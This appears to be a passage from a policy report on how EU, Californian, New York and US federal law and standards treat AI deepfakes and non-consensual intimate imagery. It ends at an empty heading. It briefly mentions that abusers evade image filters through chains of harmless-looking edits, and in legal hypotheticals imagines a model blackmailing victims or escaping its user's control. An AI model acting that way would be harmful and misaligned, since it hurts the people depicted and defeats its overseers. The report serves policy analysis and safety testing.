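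Lawmakers had reasons to draw the line there. A ban on all revealing pictures would also catch clothes shops that let customers try on swimwear virtually, and an exact list of body parts is easier to enforce than a judgement about what is degrading. But the women in the revealing pictures the ban leaves out had not consented either, and an abuser can humiliate someone without exposing any body part on the list.

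A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover. The maximum fine for breaching Article 50 or the systemic-risk duties is €15 million or 3%. Judged by these fines, the EU treats making intimate deepfakes as more serious than failing to assess a model for help with biological weapons, while developers' own frameworks rank the two the other way round.

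### One image generator under all three sets of rules

ChatGPT Images 2.5, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows how the duties fit together.

| Rules | Do they apply? | What OpenAI must do | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk | Probably, if the generator counts as part of a model trained above the threshold | Assess the four specified risks and look for others | NCII, unless OpenAI judges it systemic |
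| Article 50 | Yes | Mark generated pictures in a machine-readable way | Whether anyone should be able to make the picture |
| Ban | Yes, through the test of safeguards | Prevent NCII and child sexual abuse material, and correct failures | Political fakes, fraud and bikini pictures |

The systemic-risk row is uncertain because OpenAI has not published how it trained the generator or how much computing power it used. The reasoning model that plans pictures in thinking mode is more likely to exceed the threshold. If it does, OpenAI would have to consider whether the generator and the reasoning model together could help someone manipulate large numbers of people.

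Article 50 requires OpenAI only to mark its pictures, which it already does. Version 2.0, released in April, had an extra four months to comply, until December 2. Version 2.5 appeared after August 2, so it did not get the extension if it counts as a new system. A political consultant who uses either version to make a realistic picture of a rival taking a bribe must disclose that it is a deepfake.

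OpenAI does not intend its generator to make NCII, so a case under the ban would depend on the generator's safeguards. These let through a small share of the sexual test prompts in September, but the Regulation sets no acceptable failure rate. It calls for measures that match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A single picture that got past the filters would therefore not prove a violation, but a simple method that repeatedly got past them might.

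OpenAI would also have to act on reports. The law expressly requires misuse to be corrected, and if OpenAI responded to a report of a reliable method for undressing real people as slowly as it did to Mindgard's report in May, the delay could count as evidence that it was not meeting that requirement.

### Why the ban needs no risk tier

Biology tiers need a capability threshold because the same knowledge helps doctors and attackers. A model that explains how a virus spreads is useful, but more specific help can be dangerous, and someone has to decide where that point is. A realistic nude image of a real woman who has not consented has no comparable legitimate use. Lawmakers could therefore ban the output without setting a capability threshold.

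The ban avoids several of the problems that keep NCII out of frontier frameworks. A regulator does not have to show that one model could injure thousands of people, or that it adds much to what nudify apps can already do. The same rule applies to a cheap generator and to OpenAI's newest one. Capability still matters somewhat, because a system that cannot produce the material does not break the law, but the capability needed to fall under the ban is very low.

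OpenAI's framework sometimes lets the company relax safeguards when a rival has weaker ones. Under the EU ban, a rival's weaker safeguards are no excuse, because the Regulation requires safeguards to keep up with the state of the art. If one developer finds a much better way to block NCII, the others may have to improve theirs.

A risk tier has an advantage over the ban before release, because a framework can require tests and a documented decision while the model is still inside the company. The ban applies once a provider puts a system on the market, and it does not require the provider to publish an error rate or get a regulator's approval first. A company could therefore believe in good faith that its filters were adequate and discover that they were not only after people had been harmed.

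Lawmakers also could not easily extend the ban to other deepfakes. A reviewer can usually recognise a nude image and then has to establish whether the person agreed to it. A faked speech by a prime minister may be satire, part of a film or an attempt to swing an election, depending on where it appears and what the caption says. A cloned voice asking for a bank transfer may sound like an ordinary business call. Banning systems that can produce such material would rule out most image and voice generators, so the EU relies on labels and risk assessment instead.

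*AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, accepts that the ban was meant to address real harms but says lawmakers rushed it, because the AI Act already had a procedure for reviewing its list of prohibited practices. It also objects that companies can still export systems that are illegal inside the EU. The first objection does not weaken the case for the ban. The second is more serious for victims, since a site run from Europe could continue to make fake nude images of people elsewhere.

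### Enforcement so far

The Commission gained powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. Who enforces the ban depends on who built the product. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, supervises systems whose provider developed the underlying general-purpose model or belongs to the same corporate group as its developer, with some exceptions. It is also responsible for AI built into the largest online platforms, which would include Grok on X. For AI on these platforms, the first step is the platform's own risk assessment under the Digital Services Act, which the Commission is already using to investigate X.

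A national regulator will normally be responsible for a nudify site that uses another company's model, but some countries are not ready. Politico reported, according to UA.News, that Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed authorities under the AI Act by December 2, and that eleven other countries had only temporary arrangements. The deadline for appointing them had passed more than a year earlier. The weakest regulators may therefore have to pursue anonymous sites abroad, while the best-resourced one is responsible mainly for companies that already have filters.

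*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that nine of the ten most-visited nudifier websites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban took effect. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Their main precaution was to ask users to confirm, through a checkbox or a pop-up, that they had consent. This is unlikely to satisfy the law, under which a system made for intimate imagery should collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown rather than rely on the uploader's word.

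Mantzarlis also tested ten sites with a photorealistic picture of a nonexistent woman or man, to avoid harming anyone. None rejected the picture because of its content, eight began undressing it without payment, and six displayed a nude result for free. These results give good reason to doubt that the sites would block a photograph of a real person, but they do not prove a violation on their own, because the ban protects identifiable people. He suggests giving regulators full access to how the sites process uploads, or creating a legal way to test them with donated photographs.

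Getting other companies to stop serving the sites may work faster than pursuing each operator. Mantzarlis found that the sites relied on services from Cloudflare and Google, and found advertisements on Meta for the platform behind one of them. At least two sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. On the first day of the ban, the European Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. It made these requests under the Digital Services Act and announced no AI Act case against a nudifier.

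In its notice, the Commission also invites complaints and says that people can enforce the ban directly in court. Its draft guidelines on interpreting the ban are open for comment until January 8, 2027, so companies must comply before they have the final version. UA.News reports that 81 members of the European Parliament have asked the Commission to check whether the apps remain available and to investigate the companies that help offer or promote them.

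Members of the European Parliament may have had a personal interest in the ban. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), an audit published two months earlier, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members and found 50, including 46 women, whom the sites depicted in or associated with sexual deepfakes. This total should be read cautiously because it includes pages that advertised a nudify tool beside a member's biography and search results whose content may never have existed. The audit found manipulated imagery still online for eight members, all women.

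Shultz and colleagues want the ban to also cover those advertising pages and the misuse of open-weight models. They also note that EU law sets no fixed deadline for removing such images, while the United States and Britain now require platforms to remove them within 48 hours. The ban may lead to fewer new images, but a victim whose picture is already circulating still has to find it and report it herself.

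## Frontier AI laws in California and New York

California requires the largest AI developers to publish a frontier safety framework and follow it, and New York will do the same from January 1, 2027. Both states limit the requirement to catastrophic risks, which they define so narrowly that hardly any harm from synthetic media qualifies. A federal law and a second California law cover publishing and labelling synthetic media. None of the four laws requires developers to test how well a model makes deepfakes before they release it.

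### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It was one of more than a dozen AI laws that California enacted around that time, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025).

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. An image generator built into a large language model could be covered, but a specialised one would probably be too small and too narrow in purpose.

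Developers have three main duties:

- **A framework.** A large developer must publish its thresholds for catastrophic risk, its safeguards, and how it uses outside testers. It must review the document every year and explain any material change within 30 days.
- **A report with each new model.** Every frontier developer must state what kinds of output the model produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk.
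- **Reports to the state.** Developers have 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident", such as harm from a catastrophic risk. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious physical injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Large developers also send the office regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

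SB 53 does not set a level of danger at which a developer must hold back a model. But California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to follow its own framework, so the promises a company makes there about biological weapons have some legal force.

SB 53 gives a company's promises about deepfakes much less legal force than its promises about catastrophic risk. A company would presumably list a ban on sexual deepfakes among the restrictions in its model report, but the law's rule against misleading statements covers only catastrophic risk and the company's safety framework. A company that exaggerated how well its deepfake filters worked might violate consumer protection law, but not this rule.

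### The definition of catastrophic risk

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to harm that meets three conditions:

1. It kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes property losses or damage above $1 billion.
2. It arises from a single incident.
3. In that incident, the model does at least one of three things. It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Or it evades the control of its developer or user.

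Theft includes theft by false pretence, which covers many frauds. The definition excludes risks from information people can find elsewhere in much the same form. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

An earlier draft of the law was broader in two ways that matter for synthetic media. According to the July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), the harm could arise from a single "incident, scheme, or course of conduct", and a model's crimes counted if it acted with "limited human intervention". The final law requires a single incident and no meaningful human oversight. Legislators also lowered the casualty threshold from more than 100 to more than 50, but that does little to cover harms that fail the other conditions.

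### Three examples

The table shows how the definition applies to three cases, assuming that a model covered by SB 53 made the synthetic media in each. In the third, someone fakes a news report of a gas leak at a stadium and posts it during a match, and 60 people die in the resulting crush.

| Condition | A $25 million voice fraud | Thousands of victims of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) | A fake video that starts a deadly panic |
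|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in losses | Fails | Passes if enough victims suffer psychological harm that counts as serious injury | Passes |
| Single incident | Passes, but only for that one fraud | Fails if many users make the images separately | Passes |
| One of the listed acts | Fails if a criminal directs the fraud; passes if the model runs it unsupervised | Fails | Fails if a person asks for the video and posts it |

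The voice fraud is about the size of the one at Arup. Forty-one such frauds would total more than $1 billion, but SB 53 does not add separate incidents together. Under the July draft, a prosecutor could have argued that one gang's frauds formed a single scheme, but frauds by unrelated gangs would still have been separate.

A larger fraud could meet the whole definition. If a model chose the victims, cloned the voices, made the calls and collected more than $1 billion in one operation without human oversight, that would be theft by false pretence. SB 53 does not define "incident", however, so a developer could still argue that each call was a separate one. The law also does not specify how much a criminal must do to count as overseeing the model. Starting the model with a single instruction and checking the takings once a day might be enough to take the case outside the definition.

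NCII can easily have more than 50 victims, the number in the first condition, though SB 53 does not say whether serious injury includes psychological injury. If a user posted fake nude images of 60 pupils from one school on the same evening, the case might even count as a single incident. It would still not meet the condition on listed acts, because making a nude image of someone is not a cyberattack or any of the four listed crimes, and the model did what its user asked. A model that blackmailed the pupils on its own initiative would be committing extortion, so that case could meet the condition.

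The fake video comes closest to qualifying. It causes enough deaths in a single event, and the model clearly contributed to them. It doesn't qualify because a person requested and posted it, and because spreading a false alarm is not on the list. It could have qualified if the model had escaped its user's control and then made and posted the video.

A fake video announcement that caused only a market crash would fail an earlier part of the test, because SB 53 does not count a fall in share value as a loss. If the video reduced the value of a company's shares by $5 billion and did no other damage, the loss under the law would be zero.

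### New York's RAISE Act

The three cases would have the same results in New York. The state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now uses California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, including the single-incident requirement and the list of acts.

The similarity is deliberate. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original Act in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and announced an agreement with the legislature to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the resulting amendment, Senate Bill 8828, as aligning the Act with California's law. Hochul signed it on March 27, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026).

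The table compares SB 53 with the amended RAISE Act, using the January print of the bill from the New York State Senate (2026).

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that one has occurred |
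| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Official review of the law | Yearly advice on which models and developers to cover | Yearly report from 2028, with any recommended changes |

New York also requires large developers to file a statement of ownership and contact details and to pay for the new office. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 had far higher penalties, up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat violations.

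The last row could matter for synthetic media. California's Department of Technology must advise each year on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developers, but SB 53 does not require it to review the definition of catastrophic risk, so the law could come to cover different companies but the same harms. New York's office can recommend any change to the Act. It can also consider new reporting requirements that serve the Act's purpose, though a developer asked for deepfake test results could reply that this purpose is to prevent catastrophes.

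### The Take It Down Act

The main federal law on synthetic media, the *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, covers sexual images. It became law on May 19, 2025, and made it a crime to publish intimate images of people online without their consent. A year later, it began requiring platforms to remove such images on request.

The crime covers both real images and "digital forgeries", which are intimate images of identifiable people, created or altered with AI or other technology, that a reasonable viewer could not distinguish from real ones. Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* counts seven offences, with separate ones for real images and forgeries and for adult and minor victims. According to LegisLetter's *S. 146*, the maximum sentence is two years in prison when the victim is an adult and three when the victim is a minor, and threatening to publish an image is also a crime. A man who blackmails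 a woman with a generated nude image can therefore go to prison under this Act, even though his conduct falls outside every risk category in OpenAI's framework.

The Act punishes publication and threats, so someone who makes a fake nude image of a colleague and keeps it to himself does not commit one of these offences. The Act also requires that a forgery look real. If the image has a prominent "AI-generated" label, a defendant could argue that no reasonable viewer would mistake it for a photograph, although the label does little to reduce the humiliation.

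The removal duty began on May 19, 2026. Once a victim or anyone else submits a valid request, the platform has 48 hours to remove the image and any identical copies it knows of. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the duty, and its *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) lists social media, messaging services and apps for sharing images or video among the covered platforms. Broadband and email providers are exempt, according to *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*.

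The FTC prepared for the deadline by writing to major platforms on May 11 and opening a website for complaints, according to the National Law Review. It also advised companies to use hashing, or digital fingerprints, to stop users from re-uploading removed images. Digital Watch's *FTC guidance sets out platform duties under Take It Down Act* puts the civil penalty at $53,088 per violation. A platform that ignored 1,000 valid requests could therefore owe about $53 million if each counted as a violation.

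That is a strong reason to remove images quickly, and critics worry it is too strong. Feiner warns in *America's dangerous, messy deepfakes crackdown is here* that the Act could be more useful to government censors than to victims. The risk is plausible because a platform has only two days to decide, and wrongly removing an image usually harms it less than wrongly refusing to. A politician could exploit this by reporting an embarrassing but lawful picture as an intimate one.

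A more basic limit for victims is that the duty covers only identical copies. If a generator makes a new picture from the same photograph, the victim has to find and report that picture too. The removal duty was not yet in force during the Grok episode, but this limit would have been a serious problem then because users could produce new versions in seconds.

### California's AI Transparency Act

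California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) deals with labelling. The legislature passed it in 2024, and a 2025 amendment, AB 853, postponed its start from January to August 2, 2026. It applies to a company that makes a generative AI system with more than a million monthly users or visitors, if people in California can use it. The company must do three things for images, video and audio:

- offer a free tool that people can use to check whether a file came from its system;
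- give users the option of adding a visible label;
- put a hidden mark in each file that identifies the company, the system and the time of creation.

Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and each day counts as a separate violation. The amendment requires large online platforms to let users see provenance data starting in 2027, and makers of new cameras and phones to offer the option to record it starting in 2028.

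The Act covers popular image generators that SB 53 does not, because its coverage depends on the number of users rather than on computing power or the severity of harm. A newsroom could use the detection tools to expose the fake stadium video, but it might have to try several companies' tools, since each tool only has to recognise content made by its own company's systems, and the result could easily come too late to prevent the crush. The tools would also do little for a father on the phone with a cloned voice, who has to respond before he can upload the call to a website.

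### What no law requires before release

This division of labour helps victims. A woman who finds a fake nude image of herself can demand its removal without showing that anyone else was harmed, what the model added to existing tools, or how much computing power went into training it. It also lets the staff who assess biological weapons risks concentrate on a short list of dangers.

The content laws apply only once a file exists, and the frontier laws require assessments before release only for catastrophic risk. Neither requires a developer to check whether its generator will make fake nude images of a real person or copy a voice without permission. A developer that does check need not publish the failure rate or report widespread abuse as a critical safety incident. SB 53 took effect during the Grok episode, but it gave California's attorney general no obvious basis for pursuing the images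 themselves when he opened his investigation of xAI.

The EU's code requires developers to cover harmful manipulation, but California's list of acts does not include it either, so a developer subject only to California's law could leave it out.

### Why legislators chose a narrow definition

In 2024, before SB 53, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same author, Senator Scott Wiener, and asked a group of experts for advice. The group told policymakers to focus on "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond what society already accepts from technologies such as search engines. This is close to the idea of uplift. In its September analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection applied the advice to the listed acts and argued that each had required expert knowledge before frontier models existed.

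This reasoning does not clearly exclude deepfakes, because a convincing fake video also used to require experts, and no search engine could produce a nude picture of a particular classmate. The committee knew about these harms. In the same analysis, it lists deepfake pornography and cloned voices among the malicious uses of frontier models, and it describes deepfakes as already having real effects and loss of control as less established.

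Timing is a better defence of leaving out deepfakes. Legislators can respond to deepfakes as cases appear, as they did with removal and labelling laws, but a law passed after an engineered pandemic would be too late. A short list of risks also made SB 53 easier to pass. To reduce opposition, legislators had already dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. Adding a category for deceptive video would have caused disputes about satire and free speech that a rule on nerve agents does not.

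The law also suited companies that already had frameworks. Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because it would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many rivals already followed. The acts listed in the law closely match the three areas where the Frontier Model Forum saw a consensus forming in June 2025. Because California built on the companies' own frameworks, it largely kept the omissions that Maynard criticises.

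The opponents quoted by the committee, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, argued that the bill should focus on how dangerous a model is, not on the size of its developer, because small companies can also build risky models. They also wanted lighter penalties, so they were not simply asking for more safety. Newsom had likewise warned in his veto that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. The opponents did not complain about deepfakes, but their argument fits deepfakes particularly well, since a small image generator can already make a convincing fake nude.

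The list of acts covers 60 deaths in a chemical attack but not 60 deaths in a panic caused by a fake video. Legislators can defend the high threshold and the single-incident rule by saying that the state should reserve this law for disasters, but that doesn't explain why the two cases are treated differently. California could have kept both limits and added mass deception as a fourth act. Most voice fraud and NCII would still have fallen outside the law, but large developers would have had to consider the stadium video before releasing a model that could make it.

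## Proposals for grading synthetic media, and the limit set by open models

None of the frontier frameworks described so far has a risk tier for deepfakes, but several recent documents supply parts of one. A European standards body has published safeguards with pass-or-fail tests. An academic method scores deepfakes from 0 to 1, while a review of image generators argues that the evidence cannot support such a score. These proposals are easiest to apply to a product that its developer still controls. But people can run open-weight image models without the developer's filters, and free online versions let users with no technical skill do much the same.

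### ETSI's pass/fail tests

In October 2026, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published TS 104 275, a technical specification on deepfakes. According to Biometric Update's *ETSI releases specification to help mitigate AI deepfake risk*, it sets out how AI developers and operators can reduce the risk of harmful deepfakes, such as those criminals use to impersonate someone or pass an identity check. It calls for risk assessments, documentation, human oversight, and ways to detect and respond to misuse. Its safeguards include content filters, labels and continuous monitoring.

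ETSI organises the requirements around five stages in the life of a system. For an image editor, they might work like this:

1. **Secure design:** the developer decides whether the editor will accept photographs of real people at all.
2. **Development:** it removes abusive pictures from the training data and builds the filters.
3. **Deployment:** it tests the filters in the finished product and labels what the editor makes.
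4. **Maintenance:** it watches for misuse and repairs filters that users have learned to get around.
5. **End of life:** it shuts down old versions so that nobody keeps using one with outdated protection.

The stages come from an earlier ETSI standard, EN 304 223, which has 13 principles for protecting AI systems against attacks such as poisoned training data (Help Net Security, *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI*, 2026). When ETSI announced that standard, it promised a report applying the principles to generative AI, with deepfakes as a main subject. The report appeared in January as *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Understanding and Preventing Harm from Generative AI* (ETSI, 2026). TS 104 275 adds test scenarios and pass/fail criteria for checking whether a company's safeguards are in place.

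A shared test would fill a gap. OpenAI writes its own prompts, grades the results against its own policy and sets no failure rate that would stop a release. The EU's ban on systems that make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) requires adequate safeguards but doesn't say how often they may fail. A shared test would make it much easier for a regulator or customer to compare two products. But a technical specification is binding only if a law or contract requires it.

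A pass/fail test also sets only one threshold. Two editors can both pass although one blocks far more abuse than the other, and a developer cannot learn from the result whether a more capable model needs stronger protection. This may matter little for NCII, but it matters for abilities that a developer wants to give some users and withhold from others, such as voice cloning.

### CORTEX and the score of 0.756

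Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025) proposed a graded scale in *CORTEX*. They sorted reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures and misuse, into 29 groups and gave each group a score. The deepfake group covers face swaps, cloned voices, synthetic newsreaders and fabricated events.

The calculation starts with likelihood (L) and impact (I), each on a scale up to 5. Likelihood reflects how often a type of incident appears in the database, and impact reflects how serious it is. A formula combines them into a severity value (U) between 0 and 1:

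U = 1 − e^(−3 × L/5 × I/5)

Deepfakes have a likelihood of 4 and an impact of 5, so U is 0.909. The final score is a weighted sum of U and five other inputs.

| Input | What it represents | Value for deepfakes | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Likelihood and impact combined | 0.909 | 0.35 | 0.318 |
| Context | How sensitive the users and setting are | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.105 |
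| Governance | How much oversight the system should have | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.113 |
| Technical surface | How exposed the technology is | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.060 |
| Environment | How widely people can reach the system | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.070 |
| Residual risk | What remains after safeguards | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.090 |
| **Total** | | | **1.00** | **0.756** |

This puts deepfakes in the High tier (0.70 to 0.84), below Critical. Muhammad and colleagues conclude that developers urgently need watermarks, provenance tracking and detection before public release.

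Of the six values behind the score, only severity is specific to deepfakes, so the score contains less information about them than its three decimal places suggest. The other five values describe a general-purpose chat assistant or summariser and are the same for all 29 groups. Together they contribute about 0.438, so a failure with zero severity still scores that much, and the worst possible failure scores 0.770. No group could have reached Critical with these settings. Fourteen of the 29 are High, including mislabelled training data, and deepfakes have exactly the same score as five other groups, among them prompt injection and leaks of personal information.

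The likelihood value is based on 25 incidents. The group counts add up to 624, although Muhammad and colleagues write that they assigned each of more than 1,200 incidents to a group. An incident count is also a poor measure of harm, because one entry can describe a single forged phone call or a large number of images affecting thousands of people.

The impact rating is a judgement. The scale assigns a 4 to systemic misinformation and a 5 to physical harm, leaks of personal information and regulatory breaches. If deepfakes had received a 4, their score would still have been High, at 0.736, partly because the formula's curve flattens towards the top. Muhammad and colleagues intended the formula to amplify the most serious combinations, but raising L × I from 0 to 5 adds 0.45 to the severity value, while raising it from 20 to 25 adds only 0.04.

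To test how stable the score was, they ran a Monte Carlo simulation, repeating the calculation 1,000 times with slightly different inputs. They varied likelihood and impact by up to 10% and drew the other five values from narrow ranges around those in the table. The median score for deepfakes was 0.754, and nine in ten runs scored below 0.770. The spread is narrow largely because the input ranges were narrow, so it isn't evidence that an impact of 5 was right.

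The biggest weakness for release decisions is that safeguards have little effect on the score. Suppose two image editors are identical except that one has effective controls, with a residual risk of 0.40, and the other has almost none, with a residual risk of 0.85. They would score 0.726 and 0.793, and both would be rated High. The scores would barely reflect the difference between Grok and its more cautious rivals.

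Companies could set other weights. A score like this may help a company sort a long list of problems for its auditors, but it is a weak basis for deciding whether a particular generator is safe to release.

### Matching image abilities to the checks they defeat

In *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed image generators available up to October 1, 2026 and decided against a composite score. They argue that a meaningful score would need shared test tasks, calibrated weights, representative data on how often people encounter fakes, and comparable measures of harm, and that public sources lack these. CORTEX has to rely on assumptions for much the same things.

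They instead propose considering an image together with the decision someone makes because of it. A fake payment screenshot may cause a large loss if staff accept it as proof of payment, but none if the accounts department looks up the transaction. The table applies this reasoning to four abilities they discuss.

| What the generator can do | Check that it defeats | Safer check |
|---|---|---|
| Write clean text in a familiar layout | Looking at a notice, invoice or receipt | Ask the issuer through a known channel, or consult the payment records |
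| Keep a face the same across pictures | Comparing several images of one event | Find sources that are independent of each other |
| Add accurate details from a web search | Recognising a real street sign or logo | Confirm the event itself with a local source |
| Edit a picture repeatedly | Looking for visible flaws | Get the original record from an authenticated source |

The second row is especially relevant to newer generators. Google's Nano Banana Pro accepts up to 14 reference images and can keep five characters consistent. A fraudster could therefore make a set of photographs of an invented meeting that seem to confirm one another.

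Expert review offers only limited protection. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which 17 radiologists examined real and synthetic X-rays. Before they knew the purpose of the study, 41% spontaneously recognised ChatGPT's images as AI-generated. Once they knew that some images were fake, they were right 75% of the time on average. A hospital would do better to check whether a scan came from a known machine and matches the hospital's own logs.

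Labels also have limits, because a post can be correctly labeled as AI-generated and still make a false claim. Police in China detained someone for publishing a video of a bridge collapse in Chongqing that never happened, although the post was labeled as AI-generated.

This approach gives a bank or newsroom more useful advice than a number would. It is less useful to a developer, because whoever receives the image is responsible for most of the suggested checks. It also does little for victims of NCII, who are harmed even when nobody is deceived. The objection to a single score does not rule out levels altogether, because a developer can set separate limits for realism and filter failures without deciding how many points each is worth.

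### How experts rank the harms

Another way to decide how much attention synthetic media deserves is to ask experts. The 2025 MIT study surveyed 272 specialists on 24 risks for the period to 2030. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's.

In the study, dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks ranked highest for expected severity, followed by power centralization and false information. The study defines false information as material that AI systems generate or spread inadvertently, so a faked video in an organised campaign falls under a separate risk, disinformation and influence at scale. Neither that risk nor "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation", which includes impersonation and humiliating or sexual imagery, is in the top five.

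The experts did not regard these lower-ranked risks as trivial. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if current practices continued. Catastrophic could mean over a million deaths, over $100 billion in damage, or harm such as the collapse of democratic norms. If governments and companies made practical, affordable efforts to reduce the dangers, the experts still put five risks above 10%, including those from dangerous capabilities and from weapons and cyberattacks, but not fraud or disinformation.

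This supports putting biology and cyber first, but also suggests that ordinary safeguards would help somewhat against deepfakes. It doesn't show where sexual deepfakes belong, because the experts judged them together with scams and blackmail. An expert who considered NCII very serious and most online scams minor could give only one answer for both.

CORTEX ranks harms in a different order, with discriminatory outcomes at the top, partly because it relies on past incidents. On that basis, even a severe harm can score low if it has never happened. Forecasts can include such harms, but they depend on judgements that nobody can yet check. A sensible scale for deepfakes would need both records of actual abuse and tests of what the next model can do.

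### An illustration: three levels for an image editor

The numbers in the following illustrative scheme are invented, and no developer or standards body uses them. The scheme grades an editor of user-supplied photographs by how well it preserves a likeness, what a convincing image costs, how the product checks consent, and how often its filters fail.

Testers switch off the safeguards, give the editor photographs of 200 consenting adults, and request ten edits of each, such as new clothes or a new setting. Friends of each person then judge whether each result clearly shows that person and looks like a real photograph. The share of results that pass both checks is the likeness fidelity. Dividing the price of an image by that share gives the cost of a convincing one.

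| Level | Likeness fidelity | Cost of a convincing image | Required before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 20% | Any | A content policy and provenance data |
| 2 | 20% or more | Over $1 | Also filters that fail on under 1% of hostile test prompts, and a statement from the user that the person shown has consented |
| 3 | 20% or more | $1 or less | Also a failure rate under 0.1%, tests by outsiders, and consent from the person shown for any edit that changes their body, clothing or actions |

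Suppose an editor produces a convincing result in 1,800 of the 2,000 edits, or 90%, and charges 4 cents an image. A convincing image costs about 4.4 cents, which puts the editor at Level 3. Its filters fail on 8 of 2,000 hostile prompts, a rate of 0.4%, and its only consent check is a box for the uploader to tick. These safeguards would meet the filter and consent requirements of Level 2 but not those of Level 3, so the editor cannot be released as it is. The developer could improve the filters and build a proper consent check, or launch a version that refuses photographs of people, as OpenAI first did with Sora 2.

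Of the four inputs, fidelity and cost determine the level, while consent checks and the failure rate determine whether the protection is good enough for that level. Excellent filters therefore cannot make up for a worthless consent check, though they could in a weighted average.

The strict consent rule covers only edits that change the person, because few people would ask a dozen relatives for permission before brightening a wedding photograph. It would still stop someone from adding a silly hat to a photograph of an uncle for his birthday card without asking him first. A developer might reasonably find this too restrictive and require consent only for intimate or compromising edits, but a filter would then have to recognise those edits correctly.

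Testing the failure limit also takes many prompts. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.1%, testers need about 3,000 prompts without a failure. OpenAI's September test seems to have included 193 sexual prompts. Even with no failures, a set of that size could only rule out a failure rate above about 1.5%.

The boundaries are arbitrary. With a cost limit of 1 cent instead of $1, the same editor would drop to Level 2. Most good editors are also cheap and faithful to a likeness, so nearly all of them would probably reach Level 3. The scheme would then do less to rank editors by danger and would serve more as a common product standard, close to ETSI's approach, which may suit it better. OpenAI argues for a high severity threshold because the gravest risks need concentrated attention. That supports keeping such a scale out of the Preparedness Framework, but the scale could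 still be written elsewhere.

### What a developer can measure before release

Some of what determines the harm is measurable in advance, and some of it depends on how people get and share the images.

| Input | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Likeness fidelity | Tests with consenting adults | Users may find prompts that give better results |
| Cost per convincing image | The planned price and the fidelity score | Discounts, free trials and competition can lower it |
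| Consent checks | Attempts by testers to cheat them | How often real abusers get through |
| Filter failure rate | Hostile prompts, including repeated attempts | What share of real requests is abusive |
| Reach | Only the product's design | How many people see an image, and how quickly copies spread |

Wu and colleagues recommend testing whole sequences of edits, because a user can work toward a forbidden picture through several edits that each look harmless. The measured failure rate would then be closer to how often safeguards fail against a determined abuser.

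Reach is the hardest input to include in a risk tier, because a test of the model alone would miss product decisions such as posting Grok's images under victims' photographs. A scheme could require a new assessment when the product changes, as the Digital Services Act does for large platforms. Such changes would include connecting an image editor to a social network or letting it post. The developer would only have to notice that the product had gained a much larger audience, without predicting the number of victims.

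Monitoring also needs outside checks. In June 2026, Canada's Privacy Commissioner found that X Corp. and xAI had not obtained valid consent to use people's personal information in sexualised deepfakes. According to Wu and colleagues, the companies agreed to report quarterly and pay for annual independent audits, though the Commissioner reserved judgement on whether the new safeguards worked. Reports like these could fill the right-hand column of the table, which a developer's pre-launch tests cannot fill.

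### Why open models weaken the case for tiers

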